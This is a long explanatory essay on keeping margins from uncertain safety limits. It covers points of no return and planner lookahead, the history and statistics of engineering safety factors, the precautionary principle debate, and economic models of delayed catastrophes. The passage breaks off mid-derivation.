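# Erring on the safe side of a safety boundary when the needed lookahead is unknown

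## Limits, points of no return and lookahead

Most machines have a limit past which they fail, and the people who run them seldom know exactly where it is. Tyres wear, roads get wet, and the models engineers use to locate the limit are approximations. Engineers usually respond by keeping a safety margin, a reserve between the conditions they expect and the limit they have estimated. When they express this reserve as a ratio, they call it a safety factor. The principle is to assume that an uncertain limit lies at the near end of its plausible range, so that a mistake reduces performance rather than safety.

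Whether that is good advice depends on when the signs of trouble appear. If they appear while there is still time to turn back, an engineer can approach the limit gradually and retreat. In many systems, however, failure becomes certain before it becomes visible. A controller or planner, meaning the program or person that chooses the system's actions, can then enter the zone of certain failure while everything it can foresee still looks fine. How far ahead it can foresee matters as much as where the limit lies, and often both are unknown.

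### Failed, irrecoverable and viable states

Control theory describes a system at any moment by its state, the quantities that, together with future actions, determine its future. For a car on a straight road, speed and distance to the next obstacle are enough. The designer names the states that count as failure, such as a collision, a fall or an empty fuel tank, and these form the failure set. Every other state is either viable or irrecoverable. From a viable state, some course of action avoids failure forever. An irrecoverable state is not yet a failure, but every course of action from it ends in one. *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future* (Thomas, Luo and Ma, 2022) defines irrecoverable states this way. In the setup of *Value Functions as Control Barrier Functions* (Tan, McCarthy and colleagues, 2023), the designer specifies only the failure set, and the system's dynamics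 then determine which other states are irrecoverable.

Other fields have other names for the same division. *Inevitable Collision States* introduced that term to robotics for states from which a robot will hit something whatever trajectory it follows. In viability theory, the mathematics of staying within constraints, the set of all viable states is the viability kernel. Kalisiak and van de Panne's *Approximate Safety Enforcement Using Computed Viability Envelopes* describes the edge of that set as made up of "points of no return". Its example is a rocket with limited thrust coming down to land. If the rocket is too low for its speed, even full thrust will not prevent a crash, although it is still in the air and undamaged.

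The point of no return is the safety boundary that matters, because a rule that only keeps a system out of the failure set can become impossible to obey. *Safe Value Functions* (2021) makes this point in general terms, and *Searching for Optimal Runtime Assurance via Reachability and Reinforcement Learning* (Miller, Zeitler and colleagues, 2023) illustrates it with three states. The system starts in a safe state, where a backup controller can hold it indefinitely. An experimental controller would move it to a middle state, from which both controllers lead to failure. A monitor that checks one step ahead allows this move because the middle state is not itself a failure, and the system then fails on the next step. Checking further ahead fixes this example, but for any fixed lookahead, the path from the middle state to the failure can be made too long for the monitor to detect the failure in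 time.

A warning can come before a crash and still be too late to prevent it. *Dual Stress* (Chahine, Abanes and colleagues, 2026) simulated a small model car driving through crossing traffic and calculated, for each collision, the last moment when braking would have prevented it. The car collided in 316 of 2,000 test scenarios, and braking early enough would have prevented 309 of those collisions. Fifteen conventional detectors, based on predicted clearance, time to collision and required deceleration, together warned in time in only 146 of the 309. Adding a signal that measures how hard the car's controller is working to keep clear of obstacles raised the total to 231. The other 78 collisions also triggered an alarm, but typically about 0.05 s after the last moment when braking would have worked. The simulated traffic was designed to produce conflicts, so these proportions are no guide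 to ordinary roads.

The width of the irrecoverable zone depends on the system. In *The region of inevitable collision*, LaValle (2020) shows that for a vehicle that can only brake, the zone grows with the square of the speed and vanishes at a standstill. Its shape can also be very different from that of the obstacles. LaValle imagines a small aeroplane flying into a cave of winding corridors where no manoeuvre can save it. The whole cave belongs to the irrecoverable zone, and so does any stretch of open sky from which the plane can no longer avoid the entrance.

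### A car that brakes too late

Take a car travelling at 30 m/s (108 km/h) towards a stationary obstacle. It can brake at 6 m/s² and cannot steer around. Fraichard (2007), in *A Short Paper about Motion Safety*, gives the two standard formulas for a vehicle with speed v and maximum deceleration a:

- stopping distance = v²/2a = 900/12 = 75 m
- stopping time = v/a = 30/6 = 5 s

At this speed the point of no return therefore lies 75 m from the obstacle. Suppose now that a planner forecasts the next 2 s on the assumption that the car keeps its speed, and brakes as soon as the forecast contains a collision. In 2 s the car covers 60 m, so the planner reacts at 60 m. Full braking from there leaves a speed at the obstacle of

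√(30² − 2 × 6 × 60) = √180 ≈ 13.4 m/s,

or about 48 km/h. The planner made no error of prediction. Between 75 m and 60 m, a stretch that lasts half a second, every one of its forecasts was free of collision and every future open to the car ended in one.

The lookahead, H, is how far into the future a controller or planner predicts before it acts. Here H = 2 s. The needed lookahead, H*, is the longest time that can pass between entering an irrecoverable state and failing, however well one acts. A car that has just passed the 75 m mark will hit the obstacle after 2.5 s if it holds its speed, or after almost 5 s if it brakes as hard as it can. Since H* is based on the longest delay, H* = 5 s.

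A planner that forecasts constant speed would need only 2.5 s of lookahead to react at 75 m. The longer time matters because many planners instead search for any acceptable plan and carry on as long as they find one. Fraichard points out that such a planner can accept a braking plan that is free of collision until the end of the forecast but runs into the obstacle afterwards. With H = 2 s, a car under full braking covers 48 m within the forecast, so at 50 m from the obstacle the planner still finds an acceptable plan and drives on. The table compares the two kinds of planner for the same car.

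| Lookahead H | Forecast at constant speed: brakes at | Result | Search for any collision-free plan: brakes at | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 s | 30 m | hits at 23.2 m/s | 27 m | hits at 24 m/s |
| 2 s | 60 m | hits at 13.4 m/s | 48 m | hits at 18 m/s |
| 3 s | 90 m | stops 15 m short | 63 m | hits at 12 m/s |
| 4 s | 120 m | stops 45 m short | 72 m | hits at 6 m/s |
| 5 s | 150 m | stops 75 m short | 75 m | just stops |

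The cruder planner does better because its forecast ignores the car's ability to brake, and this pessimism acts as a hidden safety margin. The planner that searches for a plan has no such margin and needs the full 5 s. *Sampling-Based Safety Filter with Probabilistic Restrictiveness Guarantee* (Park, Sung and Ahn, 2026) states the same requirement for a safety filter, a component that changes a controller's action unless it judges the action safe. If the filter relies on braking as its fallback, its horizon must exceed the stopping time. When the lookahead can't be lengthened, capping the car's speed restores safety by shortening the required lookahead, H*.

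### Two ways of not knowing

"Unknown lookahead" can mean that nobody knows H*, how long failure takes to show, or that nobody knows H, how far ahead the decision-maker actually looks. These two problems need different remedies.

H* depends on the system and its surroundings. On a wet road that halves the braking to 3 m/s², the same car needs 150 m and 10 s to stop. If the obstacle is moving towards the car at 10 m/s, stopping is no longer enough. In Fraichard's idealised model, the car must shift into reverse and match the obstacle's speed, which takes 133 m of initial separation and nearly 7 s at the original braking rate. The stopping time is a sufficient lookahead in a static scene, but Fraichard finds no general bound for moving objects, because the inevitable collision may be arbitrarily far off. Fraichard concludes that a robot should reason over an infinite horizon, or at least until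 it reaches a safe goal. *Viability of Future Actions* (2025) notes that every state outside the viability kernel leads to failure in finite time. Each irrecoverable state therefore has its own finite delay before failure, but a system may have infinitely many such states, with no upper bound on the delays. Thomas and colleagues have to assume an upper bound to prove that their learning system is safe.

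A planner with too little lookahead can also miss opportunities. *Capability-Gated Planning* (2026) studies planners that must build a chain of tools before they can run a decisive experiment. A planner with a lookahead of H steps reaches its goal only if the chain is shorter than H, and for any H, some chain is too long. A designer can't simply make H enormous, because a learned model feeds its own slightly wrong predictions back into itself, and Thomas and colleagues warn that these errors compound as the forecast lengthens.

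The number that a planner's specification usually gives for H is at best an upper bound. One limit on useful lookahead is how far the vehicle can see. *Hope for the Best, Prepare for the Worst* (2026) models a vehicle whose sensor range shrinks as it nears the crest of a hill, and which must be able to stop for a stationary car just out of view. If a crest cuts the view to 60 m, a car at 30 m/s has 2 s of useful lookahead, however far ahead it plans.

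A planner may also fail to act on hazards within its horizon. In *Hidden Hazards* (2026), a learned driving model's plans collided in 16.1% of scenes even with undisturbed camera images, while the human drivers' actual paths never did. The median time of first contact was 4.5 s into the plan. Most of the collisions happened because the planner kept its current speed and hit a car that the human had stopped behind. Each plan was scored without replanning, so a car that replans as it drives might still brake in time.

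*ReactBench-AD* (Theodoridis, Mohandas and colleagues, 2026) tested this more directly by inserting a pedestrian or a stationary car into real driving scenes, at the point the vehicle would reach in 0.5 to 2 s, and comparing each model's plan with its plan for the original scene. The six models plan 4 to 6.4 s ahead. Four of them barely reacted, and when they failed to avoid a collision, they reduced the impact speed by less than 2 km/h. Even in the best result for any model, 62% of the plans were unsafe. Physical limits explain little of this, because excluding the cases where even hard braking at 8 m/s² could not have prevented a collision barely changed how much the models' reactions improved safety. Two of the models often described an inserted pedestrian correctly in their written reasoning and then mostly drove on, so they failed more at acting on the hazard than at noticing it. For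 anyone relying on such a model, this failure to react has the same effect as a short H.

Language-model agents show a similar pattern outside driving. *Why Reasoning Fails to Plan* (2026) finds that agents choosing one step at a time make short-sighted decisions early and rarely recover from them, even in fully predictable environments. Agents with explicit lookahead recover far more often.

The argument from delayed failure, that a system may already have passed a limit although nothing has gone wrong yet, applies when H* is unknown. The guarantees for controllers with a short lookahead apply mainly when H is unknown, because they rely on a condition the controller can check now instead of on foresight. The argument that some errors do more harm than others applies in both cases.

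### Inner approximation and conservativeness

If the point of no return is uncertain, erring on the safe side means working with an inner approximation of the viable set, which is an estimate that contains only viable states but may leave some out. For the car, a designer might assume braking of 4.5 m/s² instead of 6 and require a distance of at least v²/9, which is 100 m at 30 m/s. This set is also control-invariant, meaning that some available action always keeps the system inside it. Here, that action is braking at the assumed rate. However, a cautious estimate can still be unsafe. If rain cuts the real braking to 4 m/s², the true boundary moves out to 112.5 m and the designer's set is no longer an inner approximation.

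The same problem arises when computing the set of safe states. *Invariant, Viability and Discriminating Kernel Under-Approximation via Zonotope Scaling* (2019) requires inner approximations because a safety analysis is unsound without them. Standard algorithms, which divide the state space into a grid, do not always produce one. *A Quantitative Approach to Reach-Avoid Reachability Analysis for Discrete-Time Nonlinear Control Systems* (2025) points out that on any finite grid the computed set may be too large in some places and too small in others, so it may include unsafe states. *Real-Time Control for Autonomous Racing Based on Viability Theory* (2017) avoids this by treating the gaps between grid points as an adversarial disturbance and keeping only the states that remain safe in the worst case.

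Erring on the safe side excludes some states or actions that are in fact safe, which reduces performance. This is called conservativeness. In the car example, at 30 m/s on a dry road, it is the 25 m between 75 and 100 m. *Learning Predictive Safety Filter via Decomposition of Robust Invariant Set* (2023) measures conservativeness by the size of the safe set, while Park and colleagues measure it by how readily a filter overrides an action that had a safe continuation. Tan and colleagues observe that an estimate that declares no state safe is valid everywhere but has no practical use. In their experiments, the estimates that broke fewer safety conditions tended to cover less of the state space.

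Miller and colleagues slightly change their three-state system to show how large the loss can be. The experimental controller now returns from the middle state to the start, while the backup controller still fails from the middle state. A monitor that admits only states from which the backup works never lets the experimental controller run, although that controller could safely run forever.

There are several kinds of evidence for and against the principle. Theorems show what follows from stated assumptions, but not how often real systems meet those assumptions. Experiments, many of them in simulation, measure the benefits and drawbacks of caution in particular tasks. Service records cover real operation over long periods, but the accidents that a margin prevented are hard to count. Accident investigations can trace how people and machines passed a point of no return, but they cover only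 cases that ended badly, so they cannot show how often the same conduct ends well.

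## The argument from unequal costs of error

The usual argument for stopping short of an uncertain limit is that going too far is worse than stopping too early. An engineer who stops too early gives up some performance, while one who goes too far may lose the machine or the people in it. Nobody can tell beforehand which mistake a particular setting will be, so the engineer accepts small, frequent losses to avoid a rare, large one.

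### What the argument assumes

The argument applies only when the limit's location is uncertain, because a margin has no benefit if the engineer knows exactly where the limit is. The car in the earlier example needs 75 m to stop, so a driver who was certain of that figure, and of reacting instantly, could brake at 75 m without risk.

The argument also requires that overshooting be far worse than stopping short. If going a metre too far were as bad as stopping a metre too soon, neither side would be safer, and the best aim would be the median estimate. The true limit is equally likely to lie on either side of the median, so half of all attempts would overshoot.

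The remaining premise is that an overshoot is often irreversible, whereas an engineer who has stopped short can move closer later. Where an overshoot does no lasting harm, trial and error works better than a margin. Someone who raises a processor's clock speed until the computer crashes can restart it at a lower speed, having lost a few minutes and learned where the limit is. Trial and error also needs a timely warning, which a system with delayed failure does not give. The argument depends equally on stopping short being temporary. An authority that opens a new bridge with a low weight limit can raise the limit after load tests, so it loses the heavier traffic only for a while. But a rescue crew that waits for calmer water may find nobody left to rescue, so stopping short can also be irreversible.

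In 1953 the philosopher Richard Rudner made the same argument about evidence. He argued that because evidence never completely verifies a hypothesis, scientists must decide whether it is strong enough to accept the hypothesis, and that this depends "on how serious a mistake would be". *Five charges against the precautionary principle* (Sandin, Peterson and colleagues, 2002) quotes Rudner and applies the point to regulation. Pure science mostly guards against false positives, which are findings of effects that do not exist. For a regulator, a false negative, such as judging a highly toxic substance harmless, may be the worse error.

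According to Steel's *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle*, the most common objection to Rudner's argument is that it confuses accepting a hypothesis with acting on it. A scientist might believe that a substance is harmless and still refuse to release it. The objection has little force in the case of an engineer, who has to act by setting a level.

### How large a margin?

A simple model turns the argument into a number. An engineer chooses a level x once, such as a load or a speed, and each unit of x is worth one unit of payoff. F(x) is the probability that the limit lies below x, so that x overshoots it. An overshoot costs L. The expected payoff is

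x − L × F(x).

Raising x slightly gains one unit of payoff per unit of x and adds L × f(x) to the expected loss, where f is the probability density of the limit's position. Near the limit, the best level is the one where gain and added loss balance:

L × f(x) = 1.

Suppose the limit follows a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, with mean 100 and standard deviation σ. Solving the equation for the distance below the mean gives

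margin = σ × √(2 ln(L / (σ√(2π)))).

| Standard deviation σ | Loss L | Best margin | Best level | Chance of overshooting | Expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 100 | 10.2 | 89.8 | 2.1% | 87.7 |
| 5 | 1,000 | 14.8 | 85.2 | 0.15% | 83.7 |
| 10 | 100 | 16.6 | 83.4 | 4.8% | 78.6 |
| 10 | 1,000 | 27.2 | 72.8 | 0.33% | 69.5 |

The margin depends much more on the uncertainty, σ, than on the size of the loss, L. With σ = 5, making the loss ten times larger adds 4.6 units to the margin. With L = 1,000, doubling σ adds 12.4. To get a margin of 27.2 while σ stays at 5, the loss would have to rise from 1,000 to about 32 million. This is because the margin is nearly proportional to σ, while L enters only through the square root of a logarithm. An engineer who doesn't know whether a failure would mean a loss of 500 or 2,000 units can therefore still choose a sensible margin, but misjudging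 σ can make the margin badly wrong.

That misjudgement also does more harm in one direction than in the other. Suppose L = 1,000 and the engineer believes that σ is 5 when it is really 10. The engineer keeps a margin of 14.8, which carries a 7% chance of overshooting and gives an expected payoff of 15.8, compared with 69.5 for the right margin of 27.2. If the engineer instead believes that σ is 10 when it is really 5, the margin of 27.2 gives 72.8, compared with 83.7 for the right margin. Underestimating σ lowers the expected payoff by 54 units and overestimating it by 11, so the advice to err on the safe side applies to the estimate of σ as well as to the limit.

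In this model, caution stops being worthwhile when L is less than about 2.5σ. The equation then has no solution, because each extra unit of x adds more benefit than expected loss. With σ = 5, this happens when the loss from an overshoot is less than about 12.5 units. The formula also wrongly counts x as a gain even after a failure, so the payoff rises again at very high levels of x. The result therefore holds only near the limit.

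Two further assumptions make the model's margins too small for some purposes. The first is that the margin is chosen only once. An engineer who expects better measurements soon will lose the 14.8 units only until they arrive, so a wide first margin loses less than the model assumes. The second is that a 1% chance of losing 1,000 is as bad as a certain loss of 10. People who give bad outcomes extra weight will stay further back from the boundary. *Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* (2023) argues that this aversion to risk supports precaution better than an aversion to unknown probabilities does.

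### Where safety factors came from

Engineers kept margins long before anyone could write down F(x). *Margins in design* (Brahma, Ferguson and colleagues, 2023) reports that Isaac Elishakoff traces the idea to the code of Hammurabi, which held builders liable for collapses and so gave them a reason to add strength. More direct evidence comes from 1729, when the French engineer Bernard Forest de Bélidor suggested making walls a quarter thicker to allow for unknowns. *Safe Design* (Hansson, 2006) reports that the Oxford English Dictionary's earliest record of the term "factor of safety" is from William Rankine's manual of 1858. In the 1860s the German railway engineer August Wöhler recommended a factor of 2 for tension. Boiler explosions later in the century pushed engineers towards formal rules.

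Aircraft designers could not keep such large safety margins for long because they added too much weight. In 1900 Wilbur Wright wrote that he was building his machine to carry about five times his weight. In 1932 Shanley set out to rationalise the American airworthiness rules, which led to a safety factor of 1.5 on top of a load factor of about 6 for a typical aeroplane. Brahma and colleagues report that Shanley described these numbers in his notes as not "sacred". They were based on the properties of earlier aircraft with good service records.

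Toxicologists adopted the method in 1954. Hansson's encyclopedia entry *Safety Factors* describes how Arnold Lehman and Garth Fitzhugh, two scientists at the US Food and Drug Administration, proposed dividing the relevant dose from animal experiments by 100 to get an acceptable daily intake for people. Toxicologists now often explain the 100 as 10 for the difference between animals and humans, multiplied by 10 for differences among humans. Regulators may use factors as high as 5,000 for substances they suspect of severe effects.

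Structural engineers today often split the reserve into partial factors, a method that *Reasoning with Safety Factor Rules* (Clausen and Cantwell, 2007) sets out in simplified form. The designer takes a high estimate of the load, typically one that the actual load exceeds only 5% of the time, and a low estimate of the strength, which 95% of specimens exceed. They multiply the load estimate by one factor, divide the strength estimate by another, and check that the resulting strength is at least equal to the resulting load. With illustrative factors of 1.5 for load and 1.2 for strength, a beam with a high load estimate of 100 kN needs a low strength estimate of at least 180 kN.

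None of these rules requires the designer to maximise an expected payoff. Clausen and Cantwell compare them to the advice to stay three seconds behind the car in front. That advice reflects knowledge of brakes and reaction times, and a judgement about how much speed is worth, but the driver only has to count to three. The rule is meant to be "safe enough", not optimal. They also note that some factors have changed gradually over decades in response to events and new research, and that the reasons for the current values are sometimes lost. This makes an old factor hard to evaluate, because it may reflect experience that is missing from any surviving dataset.

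A safety factor that sounds cautious may still be too small. In a fictional example from the same paper, experiments on rats suggest that 4 mg of a substance per kilogram of body weight is harmless, and dividing by the usual factor of 10 gives a safe human dose of 0.4 mg per kilogram. But given the statistical uncertainty in the rat study and in how humans compare with rats, the highest harmless human dose could be anywhere from about 0.15 to 33 mg per kilogram. Doses between about 0.15 and 0.4 mg per kilogram therefore count as safe under the rule, even though they may be harmful.

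### Errors without a usable probability

The model assumes that the engineer knows the distribution of the limit. Safety factors are supposed to work even when nobody does. Hansson lists five sources of failure that they cover in standard accounts of structural mechanics:

1. loads higher than the designer foresaw
2. materials worse than the designer foresaw
3. an imperfect theory of how the structure fails
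4. failure mechanisms that nobody knows about
5. human error, for example in the design

Engineers can measure how loads and materials vary, and can often describe the variation with probabilities. The other three sources are mistakes in the theory or in its use, and engineers can't determine how often they occur by running tests.

Even when variation can be measured, the rare extreme values in the tails of its distribution are hard to estimate. Hansson notes that there are often too few test data on materials to show which of two standard curves fits better. The curves are nearly the same in the middle but can differ enormously in the tails, where failures happen.

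A logistic curve looks much like a normal curve but has heavier tails. If it replaces the normal curve in the model, with the mean still at 100 and the standard deviation at 5, the chance that the limit lies below 90 barely changes, from 2.3% to 2.6%, but the chance that it lies below 80 becomes 22 times larger. The best margin grows only from 14.8 to 16.2 for L = 1,000, but from 23.8 to 35.3 for a loss of a million. The shape of the curve therefore matters most for the failures with the largest losses, and a few dozen tests would rarely settle it. The finding that the size of the loss has little effect on the margin also depends on the normal curve's thin tails.

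Hansson's deeper point is that it is hard to see how a calculation could correct accurately for the possibility that it is itself wrong. Hansson illustrates this with the *Titanic*, whose hull had sixteen watertight compartments, four of which could flood without danger. People believed the ship was unsinkable, and it carried lifeboats for only about half of those on board.

Suppose that a shipbuilder presents a convincing design for an unsinkable ship. According to a risk analysis, the ship has a minute probability of sinking, and lifeboats would cost more than $1 billion for each life they could be expected to save. Hansson argues that a good engineer should install them anyway, because the analysis may be wrong and a sinking without lifeboats would be disastrous.

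The cost per life saved by lifeboats is inversely proportional to the probability of sinking. If the analysis has a 99% chance of being right and a 1% chance of having understated that probability by a factor of 10,000, the expected cost per life saved falls from $1,000 million to about $10 million. Almost all of the remaining risk comes from the possibility that the analysis is faulty, and refining the same analysis would not reduce it. However, the 1% and the 10,000 are guesses based on a judgement about how often such analyses fail, and someone who guessed lower numbers could still leave the lifeboats out.

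The same reasoning would also justify a second set of lifeboats, and then a third. Hansson's *Safety Factors* accepts that caution must have a limit and gives trees as an example. A tree with a thick trunk survives storms, even after insects have damaged it, but may lose the competition for light to taller, more slender trees. The possibility of unknown error is a reason to keep some reserve beyond what the calculation requires, but it doesn't determine how much.

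### The case for calculating the probability of failure

Critics of safety factors reply that a factor hides the probability of failure, which is what matters. *Safety, Reliability and Structural Design* takes the strictest version of this view and argues that the probability of failure should replace the safety factor. It reasons that load and strength both vary, so their ratio varies too, and a single value of the ratio has no engineering meaning beyond showing roughly where its distribution lies.

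For example, suppose two structures each have an average strength of 150 and carry an average load of 100, giving both a safety factor of 1.5. In the first, load and strength are each normally distributed with a standard deviation of 10, and the chance that the load exceeds the strength is about 1 in 5,000. In the second, both standard deviations are 20, and the chance is about 1 in 26.

Safety factors can also compound unnoticed. Brahma and colleagues cite studies of design teams that added their own margins without knowing what other teams had already assumed. Two teams that each apply a factor of 1.5 to the same load produce a combined factor of 2.25, which neither chose.

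According to the FESI Bulletin (2018), engineers began to base safety factors on statistics in the 1940s, and the theory of probabilistic design was taking shape by the 1960s. Probabilistic design has not replaced the older tools. In *Reliability based structural design*, Vrouwenvelder (2014) says that a reliability analysis should in principle be able to handle every uncertainty, but that engineers still rely on additional safety concepts such as robust design.

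Doorn and Hansson (2011), in *Should probabilistic design replace safety factors?*, conclude that probabilistic design and safety factors complement each other. Probabilistic analysis is good for setting priorities and comparing the effects of safety measures, but in most applications too much is uncertain for it to give an objective probability of failure. Safety factors remain indispensable for dangers to which nobody can assign a meaningful probability.

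This answer fits the five sources of failure well, since probabilities suit varying loads and materials, and an added reserve covers faulty theory. But doubling a beam's strength protects it from an unforeseen mechanism only if strength resists that mechanism. Against unknown mechanisms, an independent barrier can protect better than a larger safety factor. Hansson cites the planned Swedish repository for nuclear waste, which would put the waste in copper canisters, surround them with clay and bury them deep in rock. The whole series of barriers would be unnecessary by the usual standards of probabilistic analysis, but if the copper fails for a reason nobody has thought of, the clay may still hold the waste.

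### When both sides carry danger

So far, erring in only one direction has been dangerous, but regulators of health and the environment often face danger in both. Critics of the precautionary principle have argued that "err on the safe side" then means nothing. The principle is that governments should act against a serious threat before science has proved that it exists. It goes back to German environmental policy of the 1970s. The Rio Declaration of 1992 adopted a mild version, in which a lack of full scientific certainty is no excuse for postponing cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage. American law has similar provisions. In 2002 a federal appeals court held that the Environmental Protection Agency "must err on the side of caution" in setting air quality standards.

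Sunstein (2003), in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, objects that the principle in its strong form "leads in no direction at all". Strict regulation and doing nothing both create risks, so the principle forbids both. Sandin and colleagues discuss the example of pesticides. Precaution seems to require a ban, because pesticides may harm the environment. But a ban in a poor country may cause crops to fail and people to starve, so precaution seems to forbid that too. Sunstein thinks the principle appears to give guidance only because people overlook some of the risks. For instance, they notice possible losses more than forgone benefits, and vivid dangers more than dull ones.

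Making the principle more precise does not by itself remove the difficulty. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* recounts a 1997 example from Hansson. A lake seems to be dying, and the authorities could add iron acetate, which would do some harm to animals that drink the water. Scientists disagree about whether this would work. The accompanying table gives each outcome a value, with −12 for the death of the lake and −5 for the harm to animals.

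| | The treatment saves the lake | The lake recovers anyway | The lake dies anyway |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add iron acetate | −5 | −5 | −17 |
| Do nothing | −12 | 0 | −12 |

One cautious rule, maximin, is to choose the option with the least bad worst case. The authorities would then do nothing, since −12 is better than −17. Another, minimax regret, is to compare each result with the best the authorities could have achieved in the same circumstances, and choose the option whose largest shortfall is smallest. They would then use the treatment, whose largest shortfall is 5, against 7 for doing nothing. Each rule has defenders who regard it as the proper meaning of precaution. A rough probability would help the authorities more than either rule. The treatment has the higher expected value if its chance of saving the lake exceeds 5/12, or about 42%, so they need only judge whether the chance is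 above that figure.

Sandin and colleagues defend the precautionary principle against Sunstein. They argue that any decision rule gives bad advice if the decision-maker considers too few consequences, and that regulators should apply the principle to the precautions as well. They also suggest ignoring risks below some minimum probability. Steel finds these replies insufficient. A regulator who considers every consequence of a pesticide ban may still find that the principle recommends both for and against it, and a minimum probability doesn't help when the risks of banning and of not banning both exceed it.

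The philosopher Stephen Gardiner restricts the precautionary principle to cases that suit maximin. In these cases nobody has reliable probabilities, the threat is realistic, the other options could have unacceptable outcomes, and the decision-makers care little for gains beyond what the cautious option guarantees. Steel objects that these are easy cases on which many decision rules agree, so they don't show what to do when precaution is expensive or dangerous. *There is no core to precaution* rejects Gardiner's approach for a different reason. It describes a handful of precautionary practices in navigation and argues that no single decision rule captures them.

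Steel's own reply is the most useful one for engineers. It says that a precaution should be in proportion to the threat, and makes this precise with two tests. Consistency requires that the reason for a precaution not also be a reason against it. Efficiency requires choosing the cheapest precaution among those that pass. Steel's example is climate change, which could severely harm many millions of people. Estimates of the cost of an effective carbon tax range from 1% to 3.5% of world output by 2050, which Steel does not consider a catastrophe. A rule to prevent plausible catastrophes therefore supports the tax and gives no reason against it.

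The reply works when one danger is much larger than the other, and defenders of the principle maintain that this is usually the case. When both are catastrophic, Steel's test avoids the contradiction but gives no guidance, because no precaution passes it. A review of *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews adds that Steel gives no clear standard for what counts as a catastrophe, or for comparing an economic catastrophe with one in public health. The reviewer also objects that Steel's approach counts the same harm two or three times, because caution enters the science, the choice of decision rule and the rule's application. Design teams make the same mistake when they stack safety factors.

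A more formal version of the dispute continues. In 2006 Martin Peterson, a co-author of the 2002 defence, argued that the precautionary principle contradicts other reasonable conditions on rational choice. Boyer-Kassem disputed this argument in *Is the Precautionary Principle Really Incoherent?* (2017). After Peterson replied, Boyer-Kassem maintained in *The Precautionary Principle Has Not Been Shown to Be Incoherent* (2017) that Peterson had still not proved his case. Stewart returned to the dispute in *Deep Uncertainty and Incommensurability* (2025).

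The one-shot model gives a best operating point for a machine with two limits, such as an aircraft that stalls below one speed and breaks up above another. Suppose the pilot knows neither limit exactly. In the model's units, the lower limit has a mean of 80 and the upper a mean of 100, both with a standard deviation of 5, and either failure costs 1,000. A pilot who considers only the upper limit keeps the margin of 14.8 and flies at 85.2, with a 0.15% chance of breaking up but a 15% chance of stalling. The best speed is about 90, where each risk is 2.3%. If a stall cost only 100, the best speed would fall to about 87.5. The safe side is therefore away from the costlier failure, but only as far as the other limit allows. When the two failures are equally costly and the limits equally uncertain, neither side is safer, and the pilot can reduce the risk further only by learning more precisely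 where the limits are.

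## When a limit may already have been crossed

The one-shot margin model assumes that an engineer chooses a level once, before learning anything. But people approach many limits in steps, such as by pumping an aquifer a little lower each year or letting a pollutant build up. Surviving a step shows that the limit lies further on only if crossing it would already have led to disaster. Economists have worked out the best policy for disasters that follow immediately and for those that follow after an unknown delay. The delay changes the best policy a great deal, and in some cases makes it less cautious.

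### When survival proves a level safe

Tsur and Zemel (1994), in *Uncertainty and Irreversibility in Groundwater Resource Management*, studied an aquifer that salt water will ruin as soon as the water table falls below some unknown level. This can happen only when the water table reaches a new low, so any level the aquifer has already reached without being ruined will remain safe.

If the manager knew the critical level, the best plan would lead to the same water level from any starting point. When the manager doesn't know it, the best plan across a range of levels is to hold the water where it is, pumping out only as much as flows in. A manager who starts outside this range moves to its nearest edge. Inside it, the risk of lowering the water further outweighs the gain, and letting the water rise again would reduce supply without adding any safety. In one worked example, the range covers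 over 40% of the levels from which a manager who ignored the risk would keep drawing the aquifer down.

The pattern also appears outside groundwater. In *Endangered Species and Natural Resource Exploitation*, Tsur and Zemel (1994) study a river that people divert and that a species needs to survive. In *Accounting for global warming risks*, they find such a range for atmospheric pollution, where the danger lies at high levels instead of low ones. From here on, higher levels mean greater risk.

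A small invented example shows how the range arises. Let staying at level Q for ever be worth 8Q − 0.05Q², which is greatest at Q = 80. A threshold lies somewhere between 0 and 100, with every position equally likely, and crossing it costs 200 + Q. One more unit of Q then gains 8 − 0.1Q. The chance that the threshold lies within that unit, given that it is not below Q, is 1/(100 − Q). Gain and expected loss balance when

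8 − 0.1Q = (200 + Q)/(100 − Q),

which happens at Q = 40, where both sides equal 4. A planner who starts lower should climb to 40 and stop. One who has inherited a level between 40 and 80 should stay there. Someone at 60 has run a risk that was not worth running, but has survived it, and climbing down would now achieve nothing.

### What delay does to the evidence

In *Catastrophes, delays, and learning*, Liski and Salanié (2026) analyse what happens when survival no longer proves a level safe. In their model, a catastrophe is triggered when the level passes a threshold, but occurs some time later. They compare this to skating on ice that gets thinner away from the shore. After the first crack, the skater can still turn back while the ice holds, and the harm depends on how far from the shore the ice breaks. But the planner in their model cannot observe the trigger, only the catastrophe itself.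 They suggest the Greenland ice sheet as a real case, since nobody knows whether past warming has already committed it to catastrophic melting.

Triggering puts the system in an irrecoverable state, in the sense used earlier. Lowering the level afterwards may limit the damage but doesn't prevent the catastrophe. Liski and Salanié assume that the delay is exponential, which means that a pending catastrophe has the same chance of arriving each year, however long ago a step triggered it. If the rate is *a* per year, the average delay is 1/*a* years. An exponential delay can be arbitrarily long, so no finite lookahead H* is enough.

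They define the legacy of the past as the probability that past steps have already triggered the catastrophe, given that it has not yet occurred. To derive it, let F(M) be the prior probability that the threshold lies below M, the highest level reached so far. The planner can have survived in two ways:

- The threshold lies above M. This has probability 1 − F(M).
- The threshold lies below M, but the catastrophe is still on its way. A step taken s years ago that had a prior chance c of crossing the threshold contributes c × e^(−as). Call the sum over all past steps B.

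The legacy is the second possibility's share of the total:

legacy = B / (1 − F(M) + B).

Suppose the threshold is again equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 100, and the planner jumps from 0 to 20 and stays there. After t years, B = 0.2 × e^(−at), and the legacy is B/(0.8 + B).

| Years since the jump | Legacy if a = 0.1 (average delay 10 years) | Legacy if a = 0.01 (average delay 100 years) |
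|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 5 | 0.13 | 0.19 |
| 20 | 0.03 | 0.17 |
| 50 | 0.002 | 0.13 |

Twenty quiet years are good evidence that level 20 is safe if the average delay is 10 years, but almost no evidence if it is 100 years. Tsur and Zemel studied the case with no delay, where the legacy is always zero.

A planner therefore can't judge how much danger is pending from the current level alone. With a = 0.1, the legacy is 0.10 for a planner who climbed steadily to 20 over the past 20 years, 0.03 for one who jumped to that level 20 years ago, and 0.20 for one who jumped there today.

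The speed of the climb matters because old doubts fade while new steps create fresh ones. If p is the legacy and the planner sets new records at v units a year, p changes at the rate

(1 − p)(hv − ap),

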